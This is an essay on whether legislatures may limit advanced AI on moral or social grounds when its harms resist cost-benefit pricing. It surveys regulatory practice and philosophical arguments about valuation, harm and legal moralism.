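# Regulating advanced AI on moral and social grounds when its harms cannot be priced

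## How governments price harm, and where pricing stops

Governments regulate cars, drugs, power plants and much else to prevent harm, but regulation itself costs money. Officials often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether and how strictly to regulate. They compare a rule's good and bad effects, expressing them in money as far as possible. The method works best for harms that people already pay to avoid, such as car crashes and asthma attacks.

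Pricing harm works less well for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the harms people fear from it would be enormous and unprecedented. Others would affect whole populations but harm each person only slightly. Some people also object on moral grounds to particular uses of AI, such as sentencing defendants, and would still object if the AI did it well. A lawmaker who wants to act on these concerns may have no monetary estimate to offer.

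### From a harm to a number

Suppose an environmental agency is considering a limit on soot from factories. Its analysts first predict what would happen without the limit, which is called the baseline. They then draw up stricter and looser versions of the limit and predict what each would change, such as how many filters factories would buy and how many fewer people would fall ill. They put a money value on each change where they can, and reduce the value of effects that lie years ahead, which economists call discounting. Finally, they add up the costs and benefits of each version and list the effects they could not price next to the totals.

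McCabe (2026) helped write clean-air rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 2010s and describes that work in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*. Industry sent the agency predictions of what control equipment would cost, which outside experts could dispute. The agency weighed those costs against fewer asthma attacks, less heart disease and fewer early deaths. In her experience, cost figures are not always accurate either, even though they look firmer than health figures.

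Some effects already have a price, such as the cost of a filter or a hospital visit, or a day's lost wages. For the rest, economists use willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get a good or avoid a harm. They infer it from behaviour, for example from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs, or they ask people directly in a survey, a method called contingent valuation.

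The best-known use of willingness to pay concerns the risk of death. Say that each of 100,000 people faces a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from a pollutant this year, and that each would pay $100 to remove that chance. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the sum people pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

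$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

In a city of one million people, removing the same risk would prevent ten deaths on average, a benefit of $100 million. If the rule costs $60 million, it passes with a net benefit of $40 million. A stricter version that prevents two more deaths for another $50 million is not worth the extra cost, because two statistical lives are valued at only $20 million. The analysis therefore helps determine how strict a rule should be, as well as whether to have one.

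The $10 million figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death. It does not measure what a named person's life is worth or what that person would accept in return for dying. The rate also does not hold for large risks, because willingness to pay depends on what people own. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death would, at the same rate, pay $5 million to avoid a 1-in-2 chance, and most people do not have $5 million.

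Cost-benefit analysis also leaves out who gains and who loses. Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, gives the example of measures the US Treasury announced in 2024 against a tax-avoidance strategy used by large partnerships. The Treasury expected them to raise over $100 billion in ten years. When the next administration moved to undo one part of the package, it found only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in paperwork for businesses. Its analysis left out the lost tax revenue because the standard method treats a payment from one party to another as having no net cost or benefit. Leiserson accepts cost-benefit analysis for many environmental rules, but objects that for taxes and welfare payments it leaves out the effect the rule is meant to have. Lost revenue is already in dollars, so a harm can be left out of the analysis even when it is easy to measure.

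### Why a figure may be missing

When an effect has no money value beside it, the reason matters, and arguments about AI often run several reasons together.

Analysts can price a harm even when its size is uncertain. Nobody knows how much money people will lose next year to fraudsters who use AI to imitate a relative's voice, but an analyst who thinks losses of $1 billion and $3 billion are equally likely can use an expected loss of $2 billion and report the range. Insurers price fires that may never happen in much the same way. This method fails only when the analyst has no defensible probabilities, and further research may supply them.

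Analysts can sometimes quantify an effect, for example in tonnes of soot, without being able to monetise it (express it in money). In January 2026 the EPA stopped monetising the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, though it still counts the emissions its rules would prevent. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a legal commentary, the agency said its earlier money figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The usual remedy for such uncertainty is a wider range of estimates. McCabe objects that officials now have costs in dollars, health benefits without dollar values, and no clear way to compare them. AI raises similar problems. An employer could count the applicants whom software rejected before any person read their letters, but no market sets a price on having a person read them, though a survey might produce one.

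Sometimes people object to pricing a harm on principle, and better data would not answer their objection. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, mention consumers who think that genetic modification of food is "just wrong", apart from any effect on health or the environment. Some philosophers would add that values such as dignity and money are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Posner and Sunstein start from welfarism, the view that policies should be judged only by their effects on people's well-being. They reply that people often suffer when others violate their moral commitments, and that agencies should count this loss. They think the best available measure of it is what those people would pay to prevent the violation. They admit that the proposal is jarring, and that the main reason to protect a moral value is something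 other than the distress of those who care about it.

A legislator who cites dignity, fairness or self-government without a money value is relying on a non-monetised ground. The value may be missing only because nobody has done a survey to estimate it, in which case a critic can fairly ask for one. It may also be missing because the legislator would reject any figure a survey produced.

### Who has to do the weighing

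In the United States, the duty to weigh costs against benefits comes mostly from presidents' executive orders. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 barred agencies, to the extent the law allowed, from regulating unless the potential benefits to society would "outweigh" the potential costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force and requires agencies to make a reasoned determination that the benefits "justify" the costs. The new wording left more room for judgement, and the order expressly included effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider" (quoted in McCabe).

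Barack Obama's Executive Order 13563 of 2011 required agencies to quantify present and future benefits and costs "as accurately as possible", a phrase repeated in the White House's primer for agencies, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The order also allowed agencies to consider, and discuss in words, values that they could not easily put into numbers, such as human dignity, fairness, equity and how a rule's effects are shared among different groups. A federal agency may therefore cite dignity as a reason for a rule, but the order gives no method for deciding how much cost a gain in dignity would justify. One approach agencies have used is break-even analysis, which calculates how large an unpriced benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost.

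The heaviest duties fall on large rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agencies' drafts, counts a rule as economically significant if it will have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or will materially harm, for example, jobs, competition, the environment or public health (*Executive Order Submissions Under Review*, 2026). Since February 2025 the regime has also covered independent regulatory agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, both plausible regulators of AI.

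Donald Trump added a second test in January 2025 with Executive Order 14192, which the Federal Register published as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten to repeal, and it must keep its total new costs under a cap. Benefits do not offset costs under the cap, so a rule with very large benefits still counts against it. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025), OIRA's acting head, told agencies that if they had always counted medical savings from a safety rule as a benefit, they could not now count them as a reduction in cost. Rules on national security can be exempt from the cap if security is their main direct benefit and they meet a further procedural condition, which might help a rule against AI-assisted weapons. Order 12866 still applies, and Clark confirmed that agencies must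 keep assessing benefits.

Clark asked agencies to name any cost or saving they could not monetise, explain why, and invite the public to supply the missing information. The weight of each effect would then depend on its significance and certainty. Unpriced values can also support deregulation. According to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*, an OIRA memorandum of October 2025 lets agencies justify repealing a rule by qualitative factors such as private liberty and market freedom.

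Circular A-4 gives the detailed instructions for all this analysis. It is a guidance document from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office that includes OIRA. The version in force in 2026 dates from 2003. OMB had replaced it with a new *Circular No. A-4* in 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a 2025 journal article, says the newer text applied to proposed rules from March 2024. Trump's order had that text revoked, and OMB restored the 2003 version in February 2025. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports experts' objection that a statute requires peer review of such guidance, and that almost ten months later the administration had not sought any.

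The choice of version matters most for harms far in the future. The 2023 text used a standard discount rate of 2 per cent a year, while the 2003 text specifies estimates at 3 and 7 per cent. A harm of $1 billion in fifty years counts as about $372 million today at 2 per cent, $228 million at 3 per cent and $34 million at 7 per cent.

None of these orders binds a legislature. A president can instruct the agencies that answer to him but not Congress, and neither Congress nor any state legislature has a general duty to show that a law's benefits exceed its costs. Economic estimates do shape legislators' debates, but legislators are free to vote against what the estimates suggest. The Congressional Budget Office estimates how a bill would affect the federal budget, and the European Commission publishes impact assessments with its major proposals, as it did with its draft of the AI Act in 2021.

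A legislature can also exempt an agency from weighing costs against harms in money. Mondaq's commentary gives the example of the Clean Air Act, in which Congress told the EPA to set air-pollution rules by factors written into the statute, without weighing industry's costs against a money value for health. Some parts of the Act do tell the agency to consider cost, but they don't require a comparison in dollars. The commentary suggests that Congress, as a political body, understood how much people dislike putting a price on life. Such statutes override executive orders. Clark wrote that an agency must still obey a law that forbids it to consider cost, although it will generally have to find offsetting savings elsewhere.

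Whether a limit on AI requires a cost-benefit analysis therefore depends on who writes it. Congress can put the limit in a statute without one, but if it asks an agency to choose the limit, the agency must produce one for any large rule unless the statute forbids it.

### Catastrophic and diffuse harm from AI

Catastrophic harm is loss on a very large scale, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. An AI model could cause it by giving a small group the expertise to make and release a pandemic virus. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. That is several hundred times what the world produces in a year, so it no longer describes an amount that people could pay. If an analyst uses it anyway, a rule that removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $80 billion, and a rule that removes a one-in-a-billion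 chance is worth $80 million. Whether a rule is worth its cost then depends on a probability that nobody has been able to measure.

Diffuse harm is spread across many people or shared institutions, so that no one person's loss is large or easy to trace. Cheap, convincing fake video may do this kind of harm if it makes voters a little slower to believe genuine footage. Such harm is hard to price because small differences in what each person would pay to avoid it add up to large differences in the total. If 250 million adults would each pay $4 a year, the total is $1 billion; if they would each pay $1, it is $250 million. Few people could say with any confidence which of those amounts they would pay.

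Much of the legislation on such harms concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws often rely on the amount of computation used in training instead. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer can count operations before anyone has agreed on what the model might do or how much it would be worth to prevent it.

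May a legislature limit advanced AI models on moral, social or cultural grounds without first showing that the monetary benefits exceed the costs? Should it do so when the harms are catastrophic, diffuse or otherwise hard to price?

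## Arguments over whether moral objections can be given a price

A critic who asks a legislator to put a price on a moral harm assumes that a price would help. Philosophers and economists have argued about that assumption at least since 1981, when Reagan issued his order on cost-benefit analysis. Most of their examples concern pollution and factory safety, but the arguments apply to any harm that people oppose on moral grounds.

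### Consumers and citizens

*At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), by the philosopher Sagoff, describes a meeting in Lewiston, New York, where the federal government had buried radioactive waste from the wartime atomic bomb project. Parents there had learned of leukaemia among local children. One speaker suggested that the townspeople would choose to live near the waste if they knew the science and could decide in a free market, which made the parents angrier. Sagoff thinks they wanted to know what justified exposing them to the danger, and that the amount they would pay to avoid it did not answer that question.

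Sagoff explains the misunderstanding by distinguishing consumers from citizens. People act as consumers when they try to get what they want for themselves and as citizens when they judge what is right or best for the community, and the two roles often conflict within one person. Sagoff admits that he got out of a couple of tickets, which saved him $50, and then helped to vote the corrupt judge out of office. His car leaks oil but has an "Ecology Now" sticker. An analyst who inferred his values from his spending would get them badly wrong.

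Part of this argument is about measurement, and economists can accept it. Kopp, in *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, replies to Sagoff that people's preferences can include ethical concerns about the state of society. If so, a survey could ask what people would pay as citizens. The economist Robert Solow, replying to a similar critique in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), agreed that private choices can be a bad guide to what the public would sacrifice together, but called that an error of technique at worst.

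The rest of Sagoff's argument would hold even if the survey were perfect. He holds that a moral conviction is a judgement, which may be right or wrong, and that it should be tested by examining the reasons for it. Racial segregation, for example, would have been no better if its supporters had offered more money for it. When economists say that workplaces should be efficient, people listen to their arguments rather than asking what they would pay for that belief. Sagoff wants the same treatment for those who believe that workplaces should be safe.

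That seems right, but it proves less than Sagoff sometimes suggests. No sum of money can show that a conviction is correct, but the cost of acting on it may still matter. Sagoff agrees. He accepts economic constraints and the search for the cheapest way to reach a goal that the legislature has set. A review of his later work, *Price, Principle, and the Environment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly argues that he needs only the claim that economic terms cannot capture the value of protecting the environment, yet he attacks welfare economics as a whole.

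Sagoff knows of no better way to balance efficiency against moral and cultural values than legislative debate followed by a vote. A vote does not settle whether a majority may impose its convictions on people who reasonably reject them, a problem philosophers discuss under the name of public reason.

### Rights and things that are not for sale

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), Kelman treats the method as a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most satisfaction. He then describes cases in which he thinks that view goes wrong. In one, the police cannot catch the thieves troubling a city, so they frame an innocent man. Nobody finds out, and his punishment deters enough theft to outweigh his suffering. In another, an explorer promises a dying friend to return to the Arctic in ten years and light a candle. Nobody else knows of the promise, and the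 journey would be a nuisance. If only satisfaction counts, the police did right and the explorer should stay at home.

Kelman thinks it is circular for the analyst to add moral feelings to the count, such as the explorer's satisfaction at keeping his word. The explorer is satisfied because he believes that keeping the promise is right, which is what the analyst was supposed to use the calculation to find out. Counting such feelings would also make a lie more acceptable when the liar felt no guilt.

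Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission replied in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the method is for collective decisions, not private ones. That answers the example of the explorer but not that of the police, who are public officials. Solow's better answer was that, in textbook cost-benefit analysis, ethical and political principles can already override the result. Both sides can therefore agree that a favourable result does not justify framing an innocent man, but they disagree about which ordinary regulatory questions involve rights of that kind.

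Kelman quotes the claim that workers have a right to a safe and healthy workplace. DeLong, a lawyer who contributed to the replies, objects that safety comes in degrees and that one person's right is another's duty. He imagines a measure to clean a city's air that might save one asthmatic from having to leave town but put 1,000 people out of work, or might save 1,000 asthmatics from leaving but put one person out of work. Someone who asks only whether air or jobs matter more morally would treat these cases alike, though they are plainly different. DeLong is right that the numbers matter, but he shows this by counting asthmatics and jobs, without putting a money value on either.

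Kelman also argues that putting a price on something can make people value it less. Saying that a thing is not for sale shows that people value it for its own sake and helps persuade others to do the same. If people were constantly asked how much they would sell their vote for, some would begin to think it was worth less. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, makes the related criticism that recent reforms wrongly took people's preferences as fixed in advance. The effect Kelman describes is plausible, but he supports it with anecdotes and analogies, which do not show that an estimate in an agency's report makes citizens care less about clean air.

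DeLong found the idea of specially valued things silly, because he might value a family relationship and still phone less often when long-distance rates went up. But a son who phones his mother less because calls are expensive has not put a price on her. Accepting $5,000 never to phone her again is different, and would be wrong even if he spent the money well.

### Different ways of valuing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, not merely to different degrees. They use tools, admire works of art, love their friends and respect other people. Respect for a person is not a stronger form of the attitude they have towards a good tool. In her view, willingness to pay suits things that people properly value for their use, and an agency that applies it to everything treats other goods as if they were commodities.

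On Anderson's theory, a defendant who objects to being sentenced by software may be objecting that the court owed them a judge who could listen and give reasons, even if the software did not lengthen the sentence. A payment might compensate for a worse sentence, but it would not provide the judge the defendant says they were owed. The theory explains why the objection does not disappear when the software becomes more accurate. It does not settle how much a court should devote to meeting the objection, which matters because judges' time is scarce.

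Joseph Raz gives a stricter account of incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. To test for this, suppose someone cannot say whether teaching or farming would be the better career. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the teacher should make teaching better. If the person still cannot say that it is better, the careers were not equal. Raz adds that some relationships partly consist in refusing certain trades, so someone who would sell a friend for the right sum does not understand friendship.

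A defender of pricing can reply that the person choosing a career may not know which one is better. The test does not rule out that explanation, though it is less convincing for friendship, where more information would not make the sale acceptable. Justice Neil Gorsuch has since used incommensurability in a Supreme Court opinion. For regulation, it matters which version of the idea a critic means. In a weaker version, two values lack a common scale but still allow some comparisons, so a legislature could still reject an enormous cost for a trivial gain. In Raz's stronger version, some pairs of options cannot be ranked at all.

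Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, argues that every choice poses the "obvious question" of what to do, but some also pose the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. For example, a county with too few social workers to visit every child reported to be in danger might have to either let software choose which children to visit or leave some reports unread. Cost-benefit analysis may identify the less harmful option, but officials can't tell from a positive total whether that option wrongs some of the children. Nussbaum thinks the tragic question is worth facing because it makes people ask how to avoid such choices in future. The county might ask why it has so few social workers. Her argument allows officials to use cost-benefit analysis but gives them a reason to do more.

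The lawyer Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman think cost-benefit analysis is biased in practice as well as limited in principle. In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), they conclude that it repeatedly gives misleading results and has no clear advantages over other ways of setting environmental standards. They object to the prices themselves, to discounting, and to totals that hide who suffers. They also think the technical language keeps most citizens out of the argument. These are reasons to distrust many actual analyses, but the alternatives have faults too. According to Posner and Sunstein, many agencies balanced costs and benefits by intuition before Reagan's order, and outsiders could not always tell how. Environmentalists disagree among themselves about the method. The environmental ethicist Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, rejects Sagoff's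 criticisms because she thinks the method can serve environmentalists as well as their opponents.

### Posner and Sunstein's case for pricing

Posner and Sunstein accept much of what the critics say about morality but still want agencies to put a price on moral objections. They explain why with two imaginary shoppers. Jane cannot tolerate seafood and spends an extra $1,000 a year on special foods. A law requiring manufacturers to disclose seafood on labels saves her that money, so it clearly makes her better off. Sam has no intolerance but cares about dolphins, and he gives $1,000 a year to a charity that campaigns against the nets that kill them. Congress then passes a law on dolphin-safe labels for tuna, and the question is whether it makes Sam better off.

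One answer is that the law should not count as a benefit to Sam, because it serves his morals and not his well-being. Valuing the dolphins by his donation would also have absurd results. They would be worth $1 million if 1,000 people each gave $1,000, as Sam does, and nothing if everyone stopped caring about them. Posner and Sunstein agree that the dolphins' moral worth does not depend on how many people care about them.

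They reply that killing dolphins may be wrong whatever anyone feels about it, but it also makes Sam unhappy. They want agencies to measure his loss by what he would pay to prevent it. An agency that leaves this loss out undercounts the benefits of its rule, and the rule will be too weak. For example, when the EPA wrote rules to stop power plants from sucking in and killing fish, it found small direct benefits to people and kept the rules flexible. Some commenters argued that much stricter rules would have been worth their cost if the agency had counted what people would pay simply to protect the fish.

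This version avoids Kelman's circle because it does not use Sam's distress to decide whether killing dolphins is wrong. But the figure therefore can't show whether killing them is wrong, which is why Posner and Sunstein concede that observers' losses are not the main reason to protect moral values. Their theory also gives no weight to someone who would calmly pay $100 on principle but feel no worse if dolphins died, because that person loses no welfare. Survey responses that give only an amount do not distinguish this person from Sam, so they may overstate the loss to observers while leaving out the dolphins.

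The theory could also count too many moral commitments. People would pay to stop others from drinking alcohol, using contraceptives, marrying someone of the same sex or opening a shop on Sunday. Posner and Sunstein therefore argue that agencies should ignore commitments that conflict with the Constitution or with statutes, such as a wish for racial segregation. Agencies should also ignore commitments too general to measure reliably, such as delight or dismay at the existence of a new regulation, where the two sides might cancel out. Nor should they count what people would pay because of a factual mistake. If people want labels on genetically modified food only because they wrongly think it is poisonous, agencies should give them accurate information instead.

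Posner and Sunstein say that readers who think government should act only to prevent harm to others can accept the theory and apply it only where there is such harm. That limit might exclude moral disapproval of conduct that mainly concerns the person engaged in it, such as an adult talking to an AI companion at home, but still include an objection to software that sentences defendants. They admit, however, that if a neighbour really suffers because a shop opens on Sunday, the shopkeeper has affected someone else, and the conduct counts as private only if one decides to ignore that kind of suffering.

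Most of these limits do not come from welfarism. As Posner and Sunstein acknowledge, a strict welfarist might count even the segregationist's distress. In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Adler and Posner also reject the idea that government should satisfy unrestricted preferences, though they defend a suitably constrained form of cost-benefit analysis. But choosing the constraints means judging some convictions on their merits before pricing them. Sagoff has a point here, having warned in *Economic Theory and Environmental Law* (1981) that once analysts price political and moral convictions, they can justify almost any policy. The limits reduce that danger, but they make the analysis depend partly on reasons, which willingness to pay cannot replace.

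It is also hard to measure how much people would pay for a moral cause. Posner and Sunstein imagine a survey in which the average American would pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, for a total of more than $1 billion. The same survey could produce $5 for each of 1,000 other moral causes, or $5,000 a person, which is hard to believe. Charitable donations suggest a lower figure, about 2 per cent of national income for all causes together, but people may give less to charity than they would pay through a law that made everyone contribute. Posner and Sunstein do not solve this problem, and they accept that sometimes an agency can say only that the value is above zero.

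They address their argument mainly to agencies. They discuss federal rules on conflict minerals (minerals whose sale finances armed groups), prison rape and wheelchair access, where Congress had set the moral aim and left officials to work out the details. They also accept that people facing many competing moral causes may leave their elected representatives to set priorities. Votes in a legislature might then be better evidence of people's moral views than their own spending. A defender of pricing who accepts this has little basis for insisting that Congress survey willingness to pay before it passes its own limit on AI.

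### Rich and poor objectors

A dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the rich person will offer more for the same reduction in risk. Posner and Sunstein think this is less troubling than it looks, because poor people need the money for other things, such as their children's school supplies, and a rule that makes them buy more safety can leave them worse off. Federal agencies use one value of a statistical life for everyone, so they do not treat a poor person's death as a smaller loss.

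That defence works when people pay for their own protection. It is more complicated for a shared good such as clean air, where everyone gets the same amount. A standard based on rich people's valuation makes poor people pay higher prices for cleaner air than they would choose, while one based on poor people's valuation gives rich people dirtier air than they would pay for.

The defence is weaker still for moral convictions. In a town of 1,000 adults deciding whether the police may use software that recognises faces in a crowd, ten wealthy residents might think it right and be willing to pay $5,000 each to allow it, while the other 990 think it wrong and would pay $40 each to prevent it. The supporters' total of $50,000 would outweigh the opponents' $39,600, although nobody has shown that the ten have better reasons or would suffer more. The method gives them a larger say over what the town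 may do to everyone because they have more money. Economists can adjust for income or give each person's objection the same money value, though the second remedy comes close to counting votes.

Kelman notes that people usually demand far more to give up something they already have than they would pay to get it. A homeowner with a mountain view might want $50,000 to let someone block it, but be able to offer only $10,000 to have an obstruction removed. Solow pointed out that economists know this difference well. They can measure both amounts, but neither shows whether the homeowner has a right to the view. If citizens are already entitled to have a human judge decide their case, the relevant figure is what they would accept to give that up. Their income doesn't limit that figure, and some would refuse any sum. If they have no such entitlement, the relevant figure is what they can afford to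 pay for it. A legislature therefore has to decide whether citizens have the right before it can know which figure to use.

### How strict a rule should be without a price

The conflict-minerals rule would cost industry about $5 billion, which the agency thought reasonable for the purpose Congress had set. Posner and Sunstein ask what the agency should have done if a slightly more effective rule had cost $50 billion or $500 billion, or a slightly less effective one only $1 billion. They say critics who reject cost-benefit analysis have given no satisfactory answer. Calling a moral goal priceless does not help an official choose between these versions.

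Defenders of pricing often add that officials set a price even if they deny it. Adopting a rule that saves 100 lives for $1 billion implies that each life is worth at least $10 million. Kelman replies that this misdescribes the official's reasoning, because the official did not use $10 million as a premise and may learn of the figure only afterwards. He is right about that, but the figure can still reveal a mistake. If one programme spends $100 million for each life it saves and another spends $10 million, moving $1 billion from the first to the second would save 100 people instead of ten. The Federal Trade Commission economists made this point about consistency in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, and it is hard to answer when both programmes protect the same thing. It applies much less to a choice between saving lives and keeping a human judge in the courtroom.

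Some critics would answer the stringency question with what Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called side constraints. These are limits on how anyone may act, whatever good would come of breaking them. For example, the police may not frame an innocent man, however many thefts that would prevent. Such a constraint needs no price because people can always comply by not doing the forbidden thing. This approach works for a ban on a definite act, such as letting software pass sentence, though the legislature must still decide how much to spend on catching courts that break the ban. It works badly for risk because almost everything people do puts someone in a little danger, so a rule against imposing any risk of death would forbid driving.

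Other critics accept that constraints give way when the cost becomes extreme. Kelman, whose view is close to this, thinks that most rights and duties are not absolute but that costs and benefits may be irrelevant over a wide range. Such a threshold differs from a price. If the threshold for some right is $100 billion, costs of $5 billion and $50 billion are both acceptable, whereas with a price every extra dollar needs an extra benefit. But for the same reason, a threshold fails to answer Posner and Sunstein. It determines when the cost is too high, but gives no reason to prefer a rule that costs $5 billion to a slightly better one that costs $50 billion. It is also unclear why the threshold should be $100 billion rather than $80 billion.

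A legislature can set a different kind of stopping point. Sagoff discusses the Supreme Court's 1981 decision on cotton dust in textile mills, which held that the workplace safety statute did not require a cost-benefit analysis. Congress had put workers' health first, limited only by what was feasible. Under such a feasibility standard, an agency tightens the rule until technology or the industry's survival prevents it from going further. Officials can investigate those limits rather than rely only on their own sense of what health is worth. The standard's weakness is that it could require a very profitable industry to spend billions on a tiny improvement. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* says Ackerman and Heinzerling want to replace cost-benefit analysis with the precautionary principle. That principle provides less of a stopping point, because it gives a reason to act before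 the science is certain but does not by itself determine how far to go.

The most useful reply, which Ruth Chang makes in her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), is that people can often rank options without a common scale. No unit measures music against painting, but anyone can say that Mozart was more creative than a talentless painter. Similarly, a legislator can reject a $500 billion cost for a slightly clearer label without putting a price on the label.

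Suppose a law requires a person to review job applications that software has rejected. Reviewing 70 per cent of rejections costs $3 billion a year, reviewing 90 per cent costs $5 billion, and reviewing 91 per cent costs $50 billion. Going from 70 to 90 per cent adds $2 billion, but the next percentage point adds $45 billion. Even a legislator who cares a great deal about human review can reject that last step without putting a price on a review, since $45 billion could do far more for applicants in other ways. The choice between 70 and 90 per cent is harder, because both levels are defensible and, as Raz's account allows, neither may be better for some legislators.

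Willingness to pay has a real advantage there, because it would give a definite answer. If a survey found that the public would pay $1 billion for the extra twenty points, the agency would stop at 70 per cent. But on Posner and Sunstein's own account, that $1 billion measures only the welfare that observers and applicants would lose. It leaves out whatever respect the employer owes applicants, and it gives more weight to people with more money. Even if the survey shows that part of the benefit is worth $1 billion, someone still has to judge whether the rest is worth the other $1 billion of the cost.

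Side constraints can therefore still rule out definite acts, and options can still be ranked when the choice is lopsided. Thresholds can exclude ruinously expensive rules but don't determine which of the affordable ones to adopt. Between these cases, neither the critics' principles nor a survey settles how strict to be. A legislature can settle it by voting on a level and defending it to the public. An agency has a weaker claim to do so, and the Federal Trade Commission economists feared that officials who could appeal to "public values" without stating the trade-off would favour special interests or their own causes. A statute that names a moral goal but sets neither a level nor a stopping point makes that abuse easier.

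## What entitles a legislature to act on moral grounds

A legislature can settle by vote how strict a law should be, but the law then binds people who lost the vote and think its moral basis is mistaken. Philosophers disagree about when a majority may bind people in this way, and three imaginary bills illustrate how their views differ. The first would ban the sale of games in which players torture lifelike simulated people, who feel nothing. The second would limit adults to an hour a day with an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. The third would ban building any AI system that could take over government from humans.

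### Harm to others

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known answer in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle allows society to use force or law against an adult only "to prevent harm to others". Neither the adult's own good nor other people's disgust is a sufficient reason.

Mill would therefore reject the ban on torture games if the games affect only the people who play them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* gives a stronger case, taken from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which willing gladiators fight in front of a willing audience. On Mill's principle, the law may not stop them, even though their injuries are real. Mill's answer changes if a game uses a real neighbour's face, because the game might humiliate or frighten that neighbour.

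Mill would also let adults use AI companions as they choose. Two later defenders of a harm principle, H.L.A. Hart and Joseph Raz, were more willing to protect people from themselves. Hart doubted that people always know their own interests best, or that every choice that looks free is free. On his view, a legislature might limit AI companions if it had evidence that companies design them to be hard to stop using.

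The ban on systems that could take over government seems easy to justify, since the harm would be catastrophic and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Mill thought the law could act against a "definite risk of damage" to the public as well as against damage already done. But he did not say how likely the damage had to be, and nobody has measured how likely an AI takeover is, so it is unclear whether the ban meets his standard.

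Mill also never defined harm, so it is unclear what counts. Feinberg defined it as a setback to someone's interests caused by another person's wrongdoing. In this sense, an illustrator who loses customers to a better AI tool has not been harmed, any more than a tennis player who loses a match, but may have a complaint if the developer wrongfully used their drawings to train the tool. Raz defined harm as a loss of prospects, which he understood as a loss of autonomy. Suppose an AI system took over government without violence and made everyone healthier and richer. It has harmed everybody if people's interests include running their own lives, but it may have harmed nobody if their interests consist only of pleasant experiences. A legislature has to decide what people's interests include, which is a moral question, before it can apply the harm principle.

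Raz thought governments may pursue moral goals, for example by funding clubs where lonely people meet, but may coerce people only to prevent harm. His main reason was that criminal penalties, especially prison, invade a person's whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many penalties do not, citing a footballer who played top-division matches while wearing an electronic tag. The objection is even stronger for a law that fines a game's publisher, because players keep almost all of their other options.

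### Enforcing a shared morality

In 1957 a British government committee recommended decriminalizing homosexual acts in private between consenting men, because some private morality was not the law's business. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked this reasoning in a 1959 lecture, arguing that a society needs a shared morality as much as it needs a government and may use the law to defend either. Legal moralism is the broader view that the wrongness of an act is itself a reason to prohibit it.

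Devlin asked who would be worse off if one man got drunk at home every night, and then what society would be like if a quarter or half of the population did. A legislator could ask the same about AI companions. One man who prefers a chatbot to other people affects few others. If half of all adults did, everyone else would find it harder to meet friends, spouses and volunteers. Simmonds (1998), in *Law and morality*, identifies this kind of diffuse harm as a difficulty for Mill's followers, who must decide whether to count remote effects as well as immediate ones. If they count them all, the harm principle excludes very little legislation.

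Hart agreed that no society could survive without shared rules against violence and fraud. He denied that a society ceases to exist whenever its morality changes, and Devlin offered no evidence that it does. A country where many people had AI companions might change without collapsing. The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* separates Devlin's claim about collapse from a more modest one, that a majority may defend a moral environment it values. The modest claim suits the companion limit better, because supporters of the limit need not predict collapse.

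Devlin's approach also protects prejudice as readily as good customs. He wanted lawmakers to consider what twelve randomly chosen jurors would condemn after discussion, and to go by how strongly the jurors felt, whether or not they were right. Devlin concluded that the law should tolerate homosexual sex in private, but his method would have let a more hostile public punish it. Michael Moore, a later legal moralist, requires that conduct actually be wrong before the law prohibits it. He sees nothing wrong with homosexuality, so he doesn't need to ask whether the law should tolerate it. Moore's version is better because it obliges legislators to support their moral judgements with reasons that opponents can dispute.

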